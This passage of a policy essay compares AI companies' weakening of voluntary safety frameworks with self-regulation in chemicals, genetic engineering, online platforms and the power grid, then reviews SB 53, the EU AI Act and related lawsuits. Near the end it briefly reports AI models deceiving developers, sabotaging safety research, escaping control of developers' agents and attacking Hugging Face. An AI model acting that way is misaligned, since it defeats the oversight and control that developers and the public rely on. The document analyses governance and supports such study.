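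Two studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification, which should have helped if self-regulation fails for lack of outside checks. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, but serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

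The auditors certified that a company had the right management system, so it could pass while emitting as much pollution as before. This helps explain why the outside audits made so little difference.

Safety frameworks for AI have much the same weakness, because they rarely state how much risk the company will accept. Anthropic's yearly outside review also covers only its procedures. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that such reviews may do little to change what companies do unless they also cover results and a bad review has consequences.

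AI companies are easier to monitor in one way, because there are only a few of them, while the chemical association had about 180 members. But nobody could do a study like King and Lenox's for AI. The law required chemical companies to report their emissions to a public database whether or not they joined Responsible Care, and researchers know how the promise turned out because of those reports. AI has no comparable record of dangerous incidents, security failures or near misses that covers every company in the same way.

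### Genetic engineering

The nuclear power and chemical industries mostly added to their rules. Genetic engineering is a more useful comparison for judging the AI companies' revisions, because scientists in that field adopted strict rules and then relaxed them without a disaster.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the scientists feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing viruses and carry them outside the laboratory. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique a year earlier, both signed the letter.

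Researchers seem to have kept this moratorium for seven months, until about 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They did so although the field was very competitive and no law enforced the moratorium, which is evidence against the strongest version of the enforcement view. However, the moratorium was short, applied to everyone and covered only some experiments. Researchers at the few laboratories capable of the work also knew one another, and most of those laboratories relied on public money.

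The scientists at Asilomar agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions matched to the likely danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. It set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory, and required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It banned several types of experiment.

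The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his federal funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals. Private companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, but most had no NIH grants to lose.

### Why the relaxation was credible

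In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on K-12, the weakened strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. They concluded that it was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Government scientists also tested one of the worst cases. They put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into the bacteria, exposed mice to the modified bacteria, and found that these were far less infectious than the virus itself.

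The NIH proposed looser rules in July 1978, held a public hearing that September and issued the final version in December. It published its reasons and many of the comments it received. The government also enlarged the committee that advised on the rules, adding more people from outside the field. The NIH relaxed the rules further as evidence and experience built up, but in 1982 it declined to make the whole system voluntary.

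Local communities also had a say. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier genetic engineering work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of ordinary residents studied it. After hearing from both sides for months, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards.

The process had faults. The NIH both funded and regulated the research, and the organisers of Asilomar had largely left out biological weapons and wider ethical questions. Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that growing commercial interest and scientists' wish to avoid legislation shaped how the scientists presented the evidence. In her account, the public summary of the Falmouth meeting stressed the low risk of an epidemic and played down other hazards that participants had raised. Her criticism is possible partly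 because much of the record is public, so readers can compare what the scientists said with what the government did.

The episode suggests a practical test for any company that says it is loosening a rule because it has learned something:

- The company names the danger that the old rule was meant to prevent.
- It publishes new evidence that this danger is smaller than people thought, in enough detail for others to check.
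- It loosens the rule only as far as the evidence reaches.
- Outsiders see the proposal, and can object to it, before it takes effect.
- Someone other than the people who benefit has a say in the decision.

No major loosening of an AI safety framework passes this test. Anthropic came closest in October 2024, when it relaxed its rule on models that can copy themselves. It did so because it thought the danger was smaller, but it cited no results. Its reasons for dropping the pause commitment in 2026 may be good, but they concern competition and feasibility, so they would need different evidence to support them.

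The test is also harder to pass in AI. Scientists were still using the same K-12 strain in 1979 that they had studied in 1977, so their earlier results still applied. An AI company may have replaced its model by the time a long laboratory trial ends, and the new one is usually more capable. Evidence that last year's model was harmless can therefore justify a looser rule only for that model, and the company would need to run new tests before applying the looser rule to the next one.

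Companies could meet the requirements for public process much more easily. Publishing a draft and waiting 60 days for comments needs no scientific breakthrough, and the NIH was doing something similar in 1978. The delay would have some drawbacks, but it needn't hold up training or release, because the old rule could stay in force in the meantime.

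## Search engines and social media

Search engines and social networks are the earlier industries closest to AI in their owners, investors and business models. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, are also frontier AI companies, and Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Google and Meta's older promises were about advertising, personal data and harmful posts. Each company made most of these promises to its own users, without an industry body like those in nuclear power and chemicals.

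### Google and its advertisers

Before Google sold any advertising, its founders warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Brin and Page (1998) wrote this in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* while they were doctoral students at Stanford. One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying to the companies paying for them. They also thought even experts would struggle to detect a subtle bias, and wanted at least one competitive search engine to remain transparent and academic.

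This was a prediction rather than a promise. Google began selling advertisements in 2000, and advertising was its main source of revenue by the time it went public in 2004. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* that year, Larry Page made narrower promises to investors and users. Google would not accept payment for its search results or for inclusion in them, and it would label advertisements clearly. Under the heading "Don't be evil", he said the company would do good things for the world even if that meant giving up some short-term gains.

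Google has kept part of its commitment: it doesn't sell places in its ordinary search results. But in 2012 it began charging merchants to appear in its shopping results, which had been free, and it didn't bring back free listings until 2020. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission told search companies that their advertisements had become harder to tell apart from other results. Google later replaced the shaded background behind its advertisements with a small label, much as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT.

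The letter also explained why Google would have two classes of shares. The founders and other early shareholders would hold shares with ten votes each, while the public would buy shares with one vote each. Executives and directors would control 61.4% of the votes after the listing. Page argued that the two-class structure would protect Google's independence and help it meet its responsibility to give people unbiased information.

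Anthropic made a similar case for its founders' special share in 2026, so Google's experience is a useful precedent. Google's share structure protected it from impatient investors, but founders may themselves come to want what the business needs. While Page and Brin held most of the votes, Google began charging for shopping results, loosened its privacy policy and dropped its weapons pledge.

### Google's two databases

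Google's most important privacy promise came from a scandal at the advertising company DoubleClick. In 1999 DoubleClick, which tracked people's browsing across many websites, bought a data broker that held people's names and addresses. Privacy advocates objected that DoubleClick could now attach names to its browsing records. After an FTC investigation, DoubleClick sold the broker at a loss, and in 2000 the online advertising industry set up a body to write ethical codes. The industry promised to tell people when companies were collecting their data and to let them opt out.

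When Google bought DoubleClick in 2007, Sergey Brin said privacy would be Google's "number one priority" in designing new kinds of advertising, according to ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*. For nearly a decade, Google kept DoubleClick's browsing records separate from the names in its own accounts by default. It said in its privacy policy that it would not combine the two without a user's opt-in consent.

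On 28 June 2016 Google deleted that sentence. Under the new *Privacy Policy*, a person's activity on other sites "may be associated with your personal information", depending on their account settings. Google asked existing users to agree through a notice headed "Some new features for your Google Account", but turned the setting on by default for new accounts. It told ProPublica that the change was optional and reflected how people now used several devices.

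Google told existing users about the change but presented it as a set of optional features that gave them more control. Wired and The New York Times described it in similar terms at the time. Under the rules Zhu used for AI frameworks, the change would probably count as a partly announced weakening.

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Google in 2020, arguing that people couldn't have understood what they were agreeing to. A court dismissed the case on 9 December 2022, according to a summary by the law firm Allens, *Federal Court dismisses the ACCC's allegations* (2022). The ACCC reported that the court found Google had made the change only with users' informed consent and had not reduced their rights under the policy. The old promise had always allowed Google to combine the data if users opted in, so Google kept to its terms by asking existing users.

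American and European competition authorities had also missed a chance to make the promise harder to change. When they reviewed the DoubleClick purchase, Google told them that DoubleClick's contracts prevented it from combining the data. According to the ACCC, the authorities considered this but didn't rely on it when they approved the deal.

### Facebook's promise not to track

Facebook's early history suggests that competition can strengthen companies' promises. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, Srinivasan (2019), a former digital advertising executive, argues that Facebook promised privacy to win users from its rivals and abandoned the promise once most of those rivals had gone.

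MySpace was the leading social network in the mid-2000s, but parents and journalists blamed it for exposing teenagers to strangers. Facebook offered a more private alternative. It admitted only people with a university email address, and by default only classmates and friends could see a member's profile. Its 2004 privacy policy was about 950 words long and promised that Facebook did not and would not "use cookies to collect private information from any user". Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning browser.

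A company can use cookies to track people across other companies' websites by placing its own code on those sites. If a news site includes Facebook's code, a reader's browser contacts Facebook as well as the news site, so Facebook can read its own cookie and learn which article the person opened. Most advertising companies could link the visit only to a number, but Facebook could link it to a member's name.

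In November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, a system that placed such code on partner sites and published people's activity there to their friends. Members could click "No, Thanks" to keep an activity private, and a Facebook executive told The New York Times that the company then received no information about it. Within hours, the security researcher Stefan Berteau showed that Facebook still received the information, including about people who had logged out. Facebook confirmed his findings within days. After protests, it made Beacon opt-in and later closed the service.

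Srinivasan says Facebook tried again in 2010 and retreated again. In 2014, it began using people's activity on other sites to target advertisements. By then it had gone public and passed a billion users, and Google had shut its rival network, Orkut. In her view, Facebook's users had no other network to switch to and had to accept the new terms.

Some of the evidence fits her argument less well. The passages she quotes from Facebook's 2006 and 2007 policies describe cookies used for logging in, but don't repeat the 2004 promise. If Facebook had dropped that promise by 2006, it did so when it had 12 million users and MySpace had about 100 million. She also claims that 99% of American adults on social media used Facebook, but that figure doesn't show how many of them used a rival too. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* called her history "selective, although not inaccurate",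 which seems fair.

### What the regulators did

The FTC charged Facebook with deceiving its users in 2011. Among other things, Facebook had made public in 2009 some information that people might have set to private, including lists of friends. The settlement carried no fine, but it required Facebook to get express consent before overriding people's privacy settings and to hire outside assessors every two years for 20 years.

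The assessments didn't prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2018 journalists revealed that the consultancy had misused data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The accounting firm PwC had told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned of the misuse in 2015. Outside certification in the chemical industry had a similar weakness.

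In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the 2011 settlement. The fine was by far the FTC's largest privacy penalty to that point and equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement because they thought it was too lenient. Facebook's shares had risen the day news of the fine leaked, apparently because investors had expected worse. The penalty came seven years after the order from the 2011 settlement took effect, and Facebook's annual revenue had grown about elevenfold in that time.

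Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp led to a different kind of breach. When Facebook announced the deal in February 2014, WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum told users that nothing would change for them. Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing the merger, that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp users to Facebook accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp said it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising.

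The Commission found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million, well under 1% of the $19 billion purchase price, for giving it misleading information, but let the merger stand. WhatsApp's promise to its users had no legal force in that case, and Facebook would not have faced this fine if it had been candid with the Commission and changed its mind later.

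WhatsApp's promise lasted two and a half years, about as long as Anthropic's pause commitment, and Google kept its databases separate for nine years. Each company changed its practice once the change had become useful to its business. Google's change survived in court because it had asked for consent, while Facebook paid for misleading people. Regulators of this industry have been much better at punishing false statements than at holding a company to an old promise it openly wants to change.

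### Whether competition weakens promises or protects them

Srinivasan thinks competition stopped Facebook from loosening its promises, while critics of AI companies think it pushed those companies to loosen theirs. Both could be right, because the effect of competition depends on what customers want.

A hypothetical social network has promised not to track its million users. It earns $10 a year from each user, but would earn $13 with tracking. If it has a good rival and tracking would drive away 30% of its users, its annual revenue would fall from $10 million to $9.1 million, so it keeps its promise. If it has no good rival and only 5% would leave, revenue would rise to $12.35 million, so keeping the promise costs it $2.35 million a year.

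Competition has the opposite effect on a promise to pause AI training. Customers who want the most capable model switch from a company that pauses to one that doesn't. They also have little reason to reward the pause, because most of the harm from a stolen or misused model would fall on people who aren't customers. More competition therefore makes a pause more expensive for the company, but it could still help protect the privacy of chatbot conversations.

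Google's 2016 change shows that competition can both protect and weaken the same company's privacy commitments. Google had dominated search for years, so a sudden fall in competition for users doesn't explain the timing. But it also competed for advertisers, and Facebook had been tracking people by name since 2014. ProPublica described Google as one of the last companies to hold out against this kind of tracking. Google changed its policy after a rival had gone first, which looks a lot like the pattern critics see in AI.

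This matters for proposals to make AI safer by having fewer companies. A single dominant developer could more easily keep a promise to pause, since it wouldn't lose its lead. But it could also more easily break a promise not to sell users' attention or data, since it would have less to fear from those users.

### A million privacy policies

Google and Facebook are very large companies, so their histories may not be typical. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) built a much broader record from the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since 1996. They listed every website that ranked among the 100,000 most popular at any of 22 points between 2009 and 2019, then looked for an English privacy policy from each half-year in which the archive had a copy of the site.

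A program followed links from each homepage to anything that looked like a privacy policy, and the researchers trained a second program to discard the documents that weren't. In a test on 749 documents that people had labelled, about 98% of the documents this second program accepted were real privacy policies, and it found 94% of the real ones. The filtering left 1,071,488 policies from more than 130,000 websites. The researchers then removed duplicates and pages from abandoned sites, leaving about 910,000 policies for the analysis.

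The median privacy policy grew 74%, from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. It also became harder to read, rising from the reading level of an American high school senior in 2000 to that of a college student in 2019. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), a second long-run study, also found that policies had become less readable, especially when new privacy laws came in.

A policy can get longer without getting weaker. In this record, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did more to change what companies wrote than anything else in the decade. The law, which carries serious penalties, required companies to explain more about how they use data. The largest burst of changes came in 2018, when it took effect. Policies that mentioned the new rules gained an average of 136 lines in the first half of that year, compared with 15 for the others.

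Vague wording became more common too. "May include" and "may collect" were among the fastest-growing phrases, and the share of policies containing each varied by more than 20 percentage points over the period. Amos and colleagues suggest that policies may be getting more ambiguous but leave the question to later research. American law gives companies a reason to write this way. For most of the period, companies chose what to promise about privacy, and the FTC punished them if the promise was false. A company that says only that it "may" do something is unlikely to be caught in a false statement.

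The study also compared what policies disclosed with what websites did. Earlier researchers had found web beacons, invisible images used for tracking, on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites, but only 25.8% of policies in 2019 mentioned them. The true gap is probably smaller, because the policy sample included many less popular sites, and about a fifth of sites linked to another company's policy that might have mentioned beacons. These limitations cannot explain the whole gap, so few readers of those policies could have learned how much the sites were tracking them.

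### Rules about harmful posts

Social media companies wrote most of their rules on misinformation and abuse after public scandals. After the 2016 American election, Facebook told Congress that as many as 126 million people might have seen content from a Russian influence operation. The platforms later added rules on elections and, during the pandemic, on false medical claims.

In late 2022 social media companies began to withdraw some of their content rules. Free Press, an American campaign group, counted 17 policies that Meta, YouTube and Twitter (now X) had weakened or removed in the year to November 2023. Twitter stopped enforcing its rule on COVID-19 misinformation, for example, and YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech.

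The companies defended these changes much as the AI companies have defended theirs. YouTube said its election rule risked limiting political debate without meaningfully reducing harm. Meta said 10% to 20% of the posts it was removing might not have broken its rules. These are plausible reasons to correct a policy, though Meta announced its changes two weeks before the inauguration of a president who had long complained about its moderation.

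Unlike AI companies, Meta regularly publishes figures on the harm its rules are meant to limit. In the first quarter after the change, it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. But violent and graphic content rose from six or seven of every 10,000 views on Facebook to about nine, and bullying and harassment rose slightly. By Meta's own figures, then, it got part of the correction it wanted, but users saw somewhat more harmful content. Outsiders can't fully check these figures, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

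Outside researchers measured hate speech on X instead. Daniel Hickey and colleagues reported in PLOS One in 2025 that its weekly rate was about 50% higher in the months after Elon Musk bought the platform than in the months before. They couldn't show that his rule changes caused the rise, because he also cut staff and restored banned accounts, and some of the increase began just before the purchase. Researchers have since lost the free access to X's data that made such studies possible.

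### The European disinformation code

The European Union's code on disinformation is the closest parallel to the AI companies' joint pledges. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the first version in 2018, under pressure from the European Commission. A stronger version in June 2022 had 44 commitments, divided into 128 specific measures, and each company chose which ones to accept. Twitter left the code in May 2023.

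The Commission planned to give the code legal standing under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. From July 2025, independent auditors would check whether the largest platforms had kept the commitments they had signed. In January 2025, companies submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger rules on platforms, compared these with the 2022 lists and found that the largest companies had dropped about 31% of the measures they had accepted. They dropped fact-checking measures especially often. Google had told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos.

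Some of the withdrawals have innocent explanations. For example, the EU was introducing a separate law on political advertising, which made some of the code's measures less necessary. Fact-checking had also become unpopular with the incoming US administration.

The timing still fits the idea that companies make more generous promises when nobody can enforce them. It fits less well with the related prediction that promises become firmer as a law approaches. This law applied to what companies had promised, and they could still promise less. A company that expects an audit has good reason to withdraw beforehand from any commitment it might fail to meet. The remaining commitments may be worth more than before, because someone will check them.

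### Comparing the numbers with AI

The figure for the disinformation code can be roughly compared with Zhu's count of changes in AI frameworks, since both trace what happened to a list of existing commitments. Zhu found that 43% of the commitments in AI frameworks had been weakened, removed or moved between one version and the next, while platforms dropped 31% of their measures under the code. The code figure counts only complete withdrawals, so it could have been higher under Zhu's broader rules. Because the periods and companies also differ, the gap between the two figures is too small to show that either industry was more reliable.

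| Measure | What it counts | Comparable with Zhu's count? |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation code, 2022 to 2025 | Share of accepted measures that platforms later dropped | Roughly, but it leaves out measures that only became weaker |
| Free Press, 2022 to 2023 | Policies that three platforms weakened or removed | No, because the total number of policies is unknown |
| Amos and colleagues, 2000 to 2019 | Length, wording and reading level of whole policies | No, because it doesn't record whether a promise became weaker |
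| Meta's reports, 2025 | Share of views that contain harmful content | No, because it measures conduct |

Free Press's count of 17 weakened policies is the easiest of these figures to misuse, because it doesn't show how many such policies the three platforms had in total. Seventeen would be half of 34 policies but 5% of 340. Free Press also set out to find rollbacks, and didn't count the new rules that the platforms introduced in the same year.

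None of these studies reports a rate of silent changes, as Zhu does. Researchers could calculate one with Zhu's method, because the Internet Archive has kept the old privacy policies and many companies announced their revisions by email or blog post.

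## From voluntary promise to legal duty

The platforms had dropped many of the measures they once accepted under Europe's disinformation code by the time auditors could check compliance. American electricity companies moved more completely from voluntary rules to law about twenty years ago.

### How the grid's standards became law

After a large blackout in 1965, American utilities set up a council to write voluntary reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. By the late 1990s the council was asking Congress to make them mandatory, but Congress did nothing until after the blackout of 14 August 2003. That day, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, and the failure spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that the Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, had broken several of the council's standards, but nobody could fine it for doing so.

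In 2005 Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) power to approve standards and choose a body to enforce them. FERC chose the council in July 2006 and approved 83 of its standards in March 2007. Those standards became mandatory on 18 June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

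The industry still drafts the standards and votes on them. But FERC can reject a draft or order the council to write a new standard, and no utility can loosen a standard for itself.

Some precautions stayed voluntary for longer. After cold weather knocked out power plants in Texas in 2011, federal officials recommended that owners protect their equipment from freezing, but didn't require it. Many plants froze in February 2021, and more than 200 people died in the storm and the blackouts. Mandatory cold-weather standards followed in 2023. The recommendation clearly hadn't been enough, though a binding rule might not have prevented the blackouts either, because the 2021 storm was worse than the earlier one.

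### What the AI laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, such a company must write a safety framework, publish it, comply with it and review it every year. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover specified subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

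Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Companies that fail to publish or report, or that make materially false statements about compliance, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties.

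The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company with the full set of duties, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If a company gained $50 million by releasing a model before a promised safeguard was ready, then even if it were certain to be caught, a court would have to find more than 50 violations before the fines exceeded the gain.

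The law also lets companies choose their own thresholds, though they must state them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53 and expects them to return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois has since passed its own audit law.

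The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor negotiated a weaker version, much closer to California's law, that dropped the ban and cut the fines to a tenth. It still requires faster reporting of incidents than California does, within 72 hours, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

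The European Union has much stronger penalties. Its code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Most leading companies signed in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It gained these powers only in August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

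| Rules | In force | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grid standards | June 2007 | Follow standards approved by a federal regulator | $1 million per violation per day (since raised for inflation) |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
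| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Explaining a revision without listing the changes

California and the EU both regulate how companies revise their frameworks, but neither makes them list every commitment they changed. California requires companies to justify changes, and the European code calls for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a general description satisfies both. Suppose a company promises six tests before each release and later cuts them to three. It could justify the change by writing that it had "streamlined testing in light of experience", without disclosing that it had dropped three tests.

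The justification duty has not visibly made revisions clearer. On the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in revisions published before SB 53 took effect, and 67% were silent in those published after. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause because there were only three revisions before that date and five after.

Those figures exclude xAI, which made 44 material changes in its June 2026 revision alone. Zhu found no explanation for any of them. If xAI meets the law's revenue test, it seems to have owed the public a justification. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law, and xAI could argue that its changes weren't a "material modification", which the law doesn't define.

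In its separate compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog in addition to the justification that California requires. The changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers cannot check the company's account of what it changed.

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list each material change and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. A company could satisfy this duty with a redline and almost no effort, but it could also bury an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. The list would also help auditors, because an auditor who works only from the current text will treat every unannounced weakening as the normal standard. Without it, auditors under laws like Illinois's could be checking companies against promises the companies have already weakened.

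### Whether binding promises become weaker ones

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises twelve safety tests and runs ten, while another promises four and runs all four. Only the first has broken its promise, although it tested its model much more thoroughly.

Some evidence supports this worry. The platforms cut back their promises shortly before the disinformation code became auditable, and Microsoft cited regulatory obligations when it halved the frequency of its framework reviews. Anthropic published version 3.0 eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Karnofsky says news about regulation didn't prompt the rewrite, but the rewrite moved demanding safeguards into a list of industry recommendations, which leaves a prosecutor less to enforce.

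However, Zhu's figures don't show a general rush to weaken commitments. Of the existing commitments that changed materially before the law took effect, 78% became weaker, compared with 72% of those that changed afterwards. The samples are small, and companies could have prepared for the law before it took effect.

SB 53 limits the problem a little by listing subjects that companies must cover, but a company can still write "may" where it used to write "will". The power grid's rules don't have this weakness, because a utility can't follow a looser standard unless the rest of the industry and a federal regulator agree.

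### The first allegation under SB 53

The first public test came five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

The Midas Project claimed that this rating required safeguards that OpenAI hadn't put in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing and that its internal safety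 experts agreed.

OpenAI acknowledged that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitute measures.

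Even if OpenAI was right about the model, it handled the rule badly. It could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons, as the law allows. Instead, it explained what the rule meant in the same document where it reported having followed it. If companies can do this freely, the duty to comply with a framework will not restrain them much.

Punishing OpenAI also carries a risk, because it had given the model the higher rating as a precaution. If a cautious rating exposes a company to a lawsuit, the next company may wait for proof before assigning one. Karnofsky described a similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy, where the possible consequence was a pause rather than a fine.

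California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty has become public since.

### Lawsuits under older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 may have been a poor fit for that incident. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the attack did neither. However, the definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The state instead brought its two claims under a general law against unfair business practices and the law on public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

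The unfair-practices claim is based partly on OpenAI's promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details, an allegation repeated in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

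OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had investigated openly and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by OpenAI's company and one by its foundation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. An injunction restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost far more, just as the Peach Bottom shutdown cost its owner far more than the fine.

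Fifteen other states demanded answers about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Advocacy groups are using the same unfair-practices law to get around SB 53's ban on private suits. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups cite the companies' warnings as evidence, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the suit succeeds, companies may act more carefully, but they may also be less frank about the danger.

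### The pledges of late 2026

While the states were suing, the federal government went back to voluntary pledges. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories of the 29 September White House accord promised four things: internal controls that monitor what their models can do and stop the models from hacking into systems, enough authority for the staff who run those controls, outside assessments, and a review by an independent committee of the board.

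The accord covers a narrower subject than the 2023 White House pledges but is more specific about who inside a company should check its work. xAI, which never signed the pledges, has joined the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft, which did sign them, have not.

The government added deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how they will introduce the controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They made a softer promise about board review, that each company "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

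Outsiders can check most of these steps if the companies announce them. They will find it harder to tell whether an auditor is any good, since each company hires its own. The White House statement doesn't say what happens after a bad audit, and LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown whether a company would face any consequences for missing a deadline. A state attorney general might be able to sue a company that falsely claimed to have met a deadline, but a company that openly missed one would probably risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Some companies may take that displeasure seriously, given how the government treated Anthropic over its Pentagon contract, but the risk depends on what the president wants.

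The Dumfries House Principles, which appeared in early December, are much vaguer. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ten principles include keeping humans in control, protecting the environment and building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

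The principles emphasize the environment and human dignity, which is unusual in pledges by frontier AI companies. But LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they bind anyone, and a principle as broad as honesty by design gives an auditor little to test.

### Companies that now ask for regulation

OpenAI and other companies raised concerns about SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called the law an "important foundation" and asked California to strengthen it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for signs that the models might break into other organisations' systems.

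OpenAI had just begun expensive monitoring of this kind, so the amendment would have imposed similar costs on its rivals. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to support a good rule. The case also supports Karnofsky's prediction that companies' existing practices would be the easiest to turn into law.

Anthropic has asked for more regulation. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. He still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposal partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that companies blaming a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

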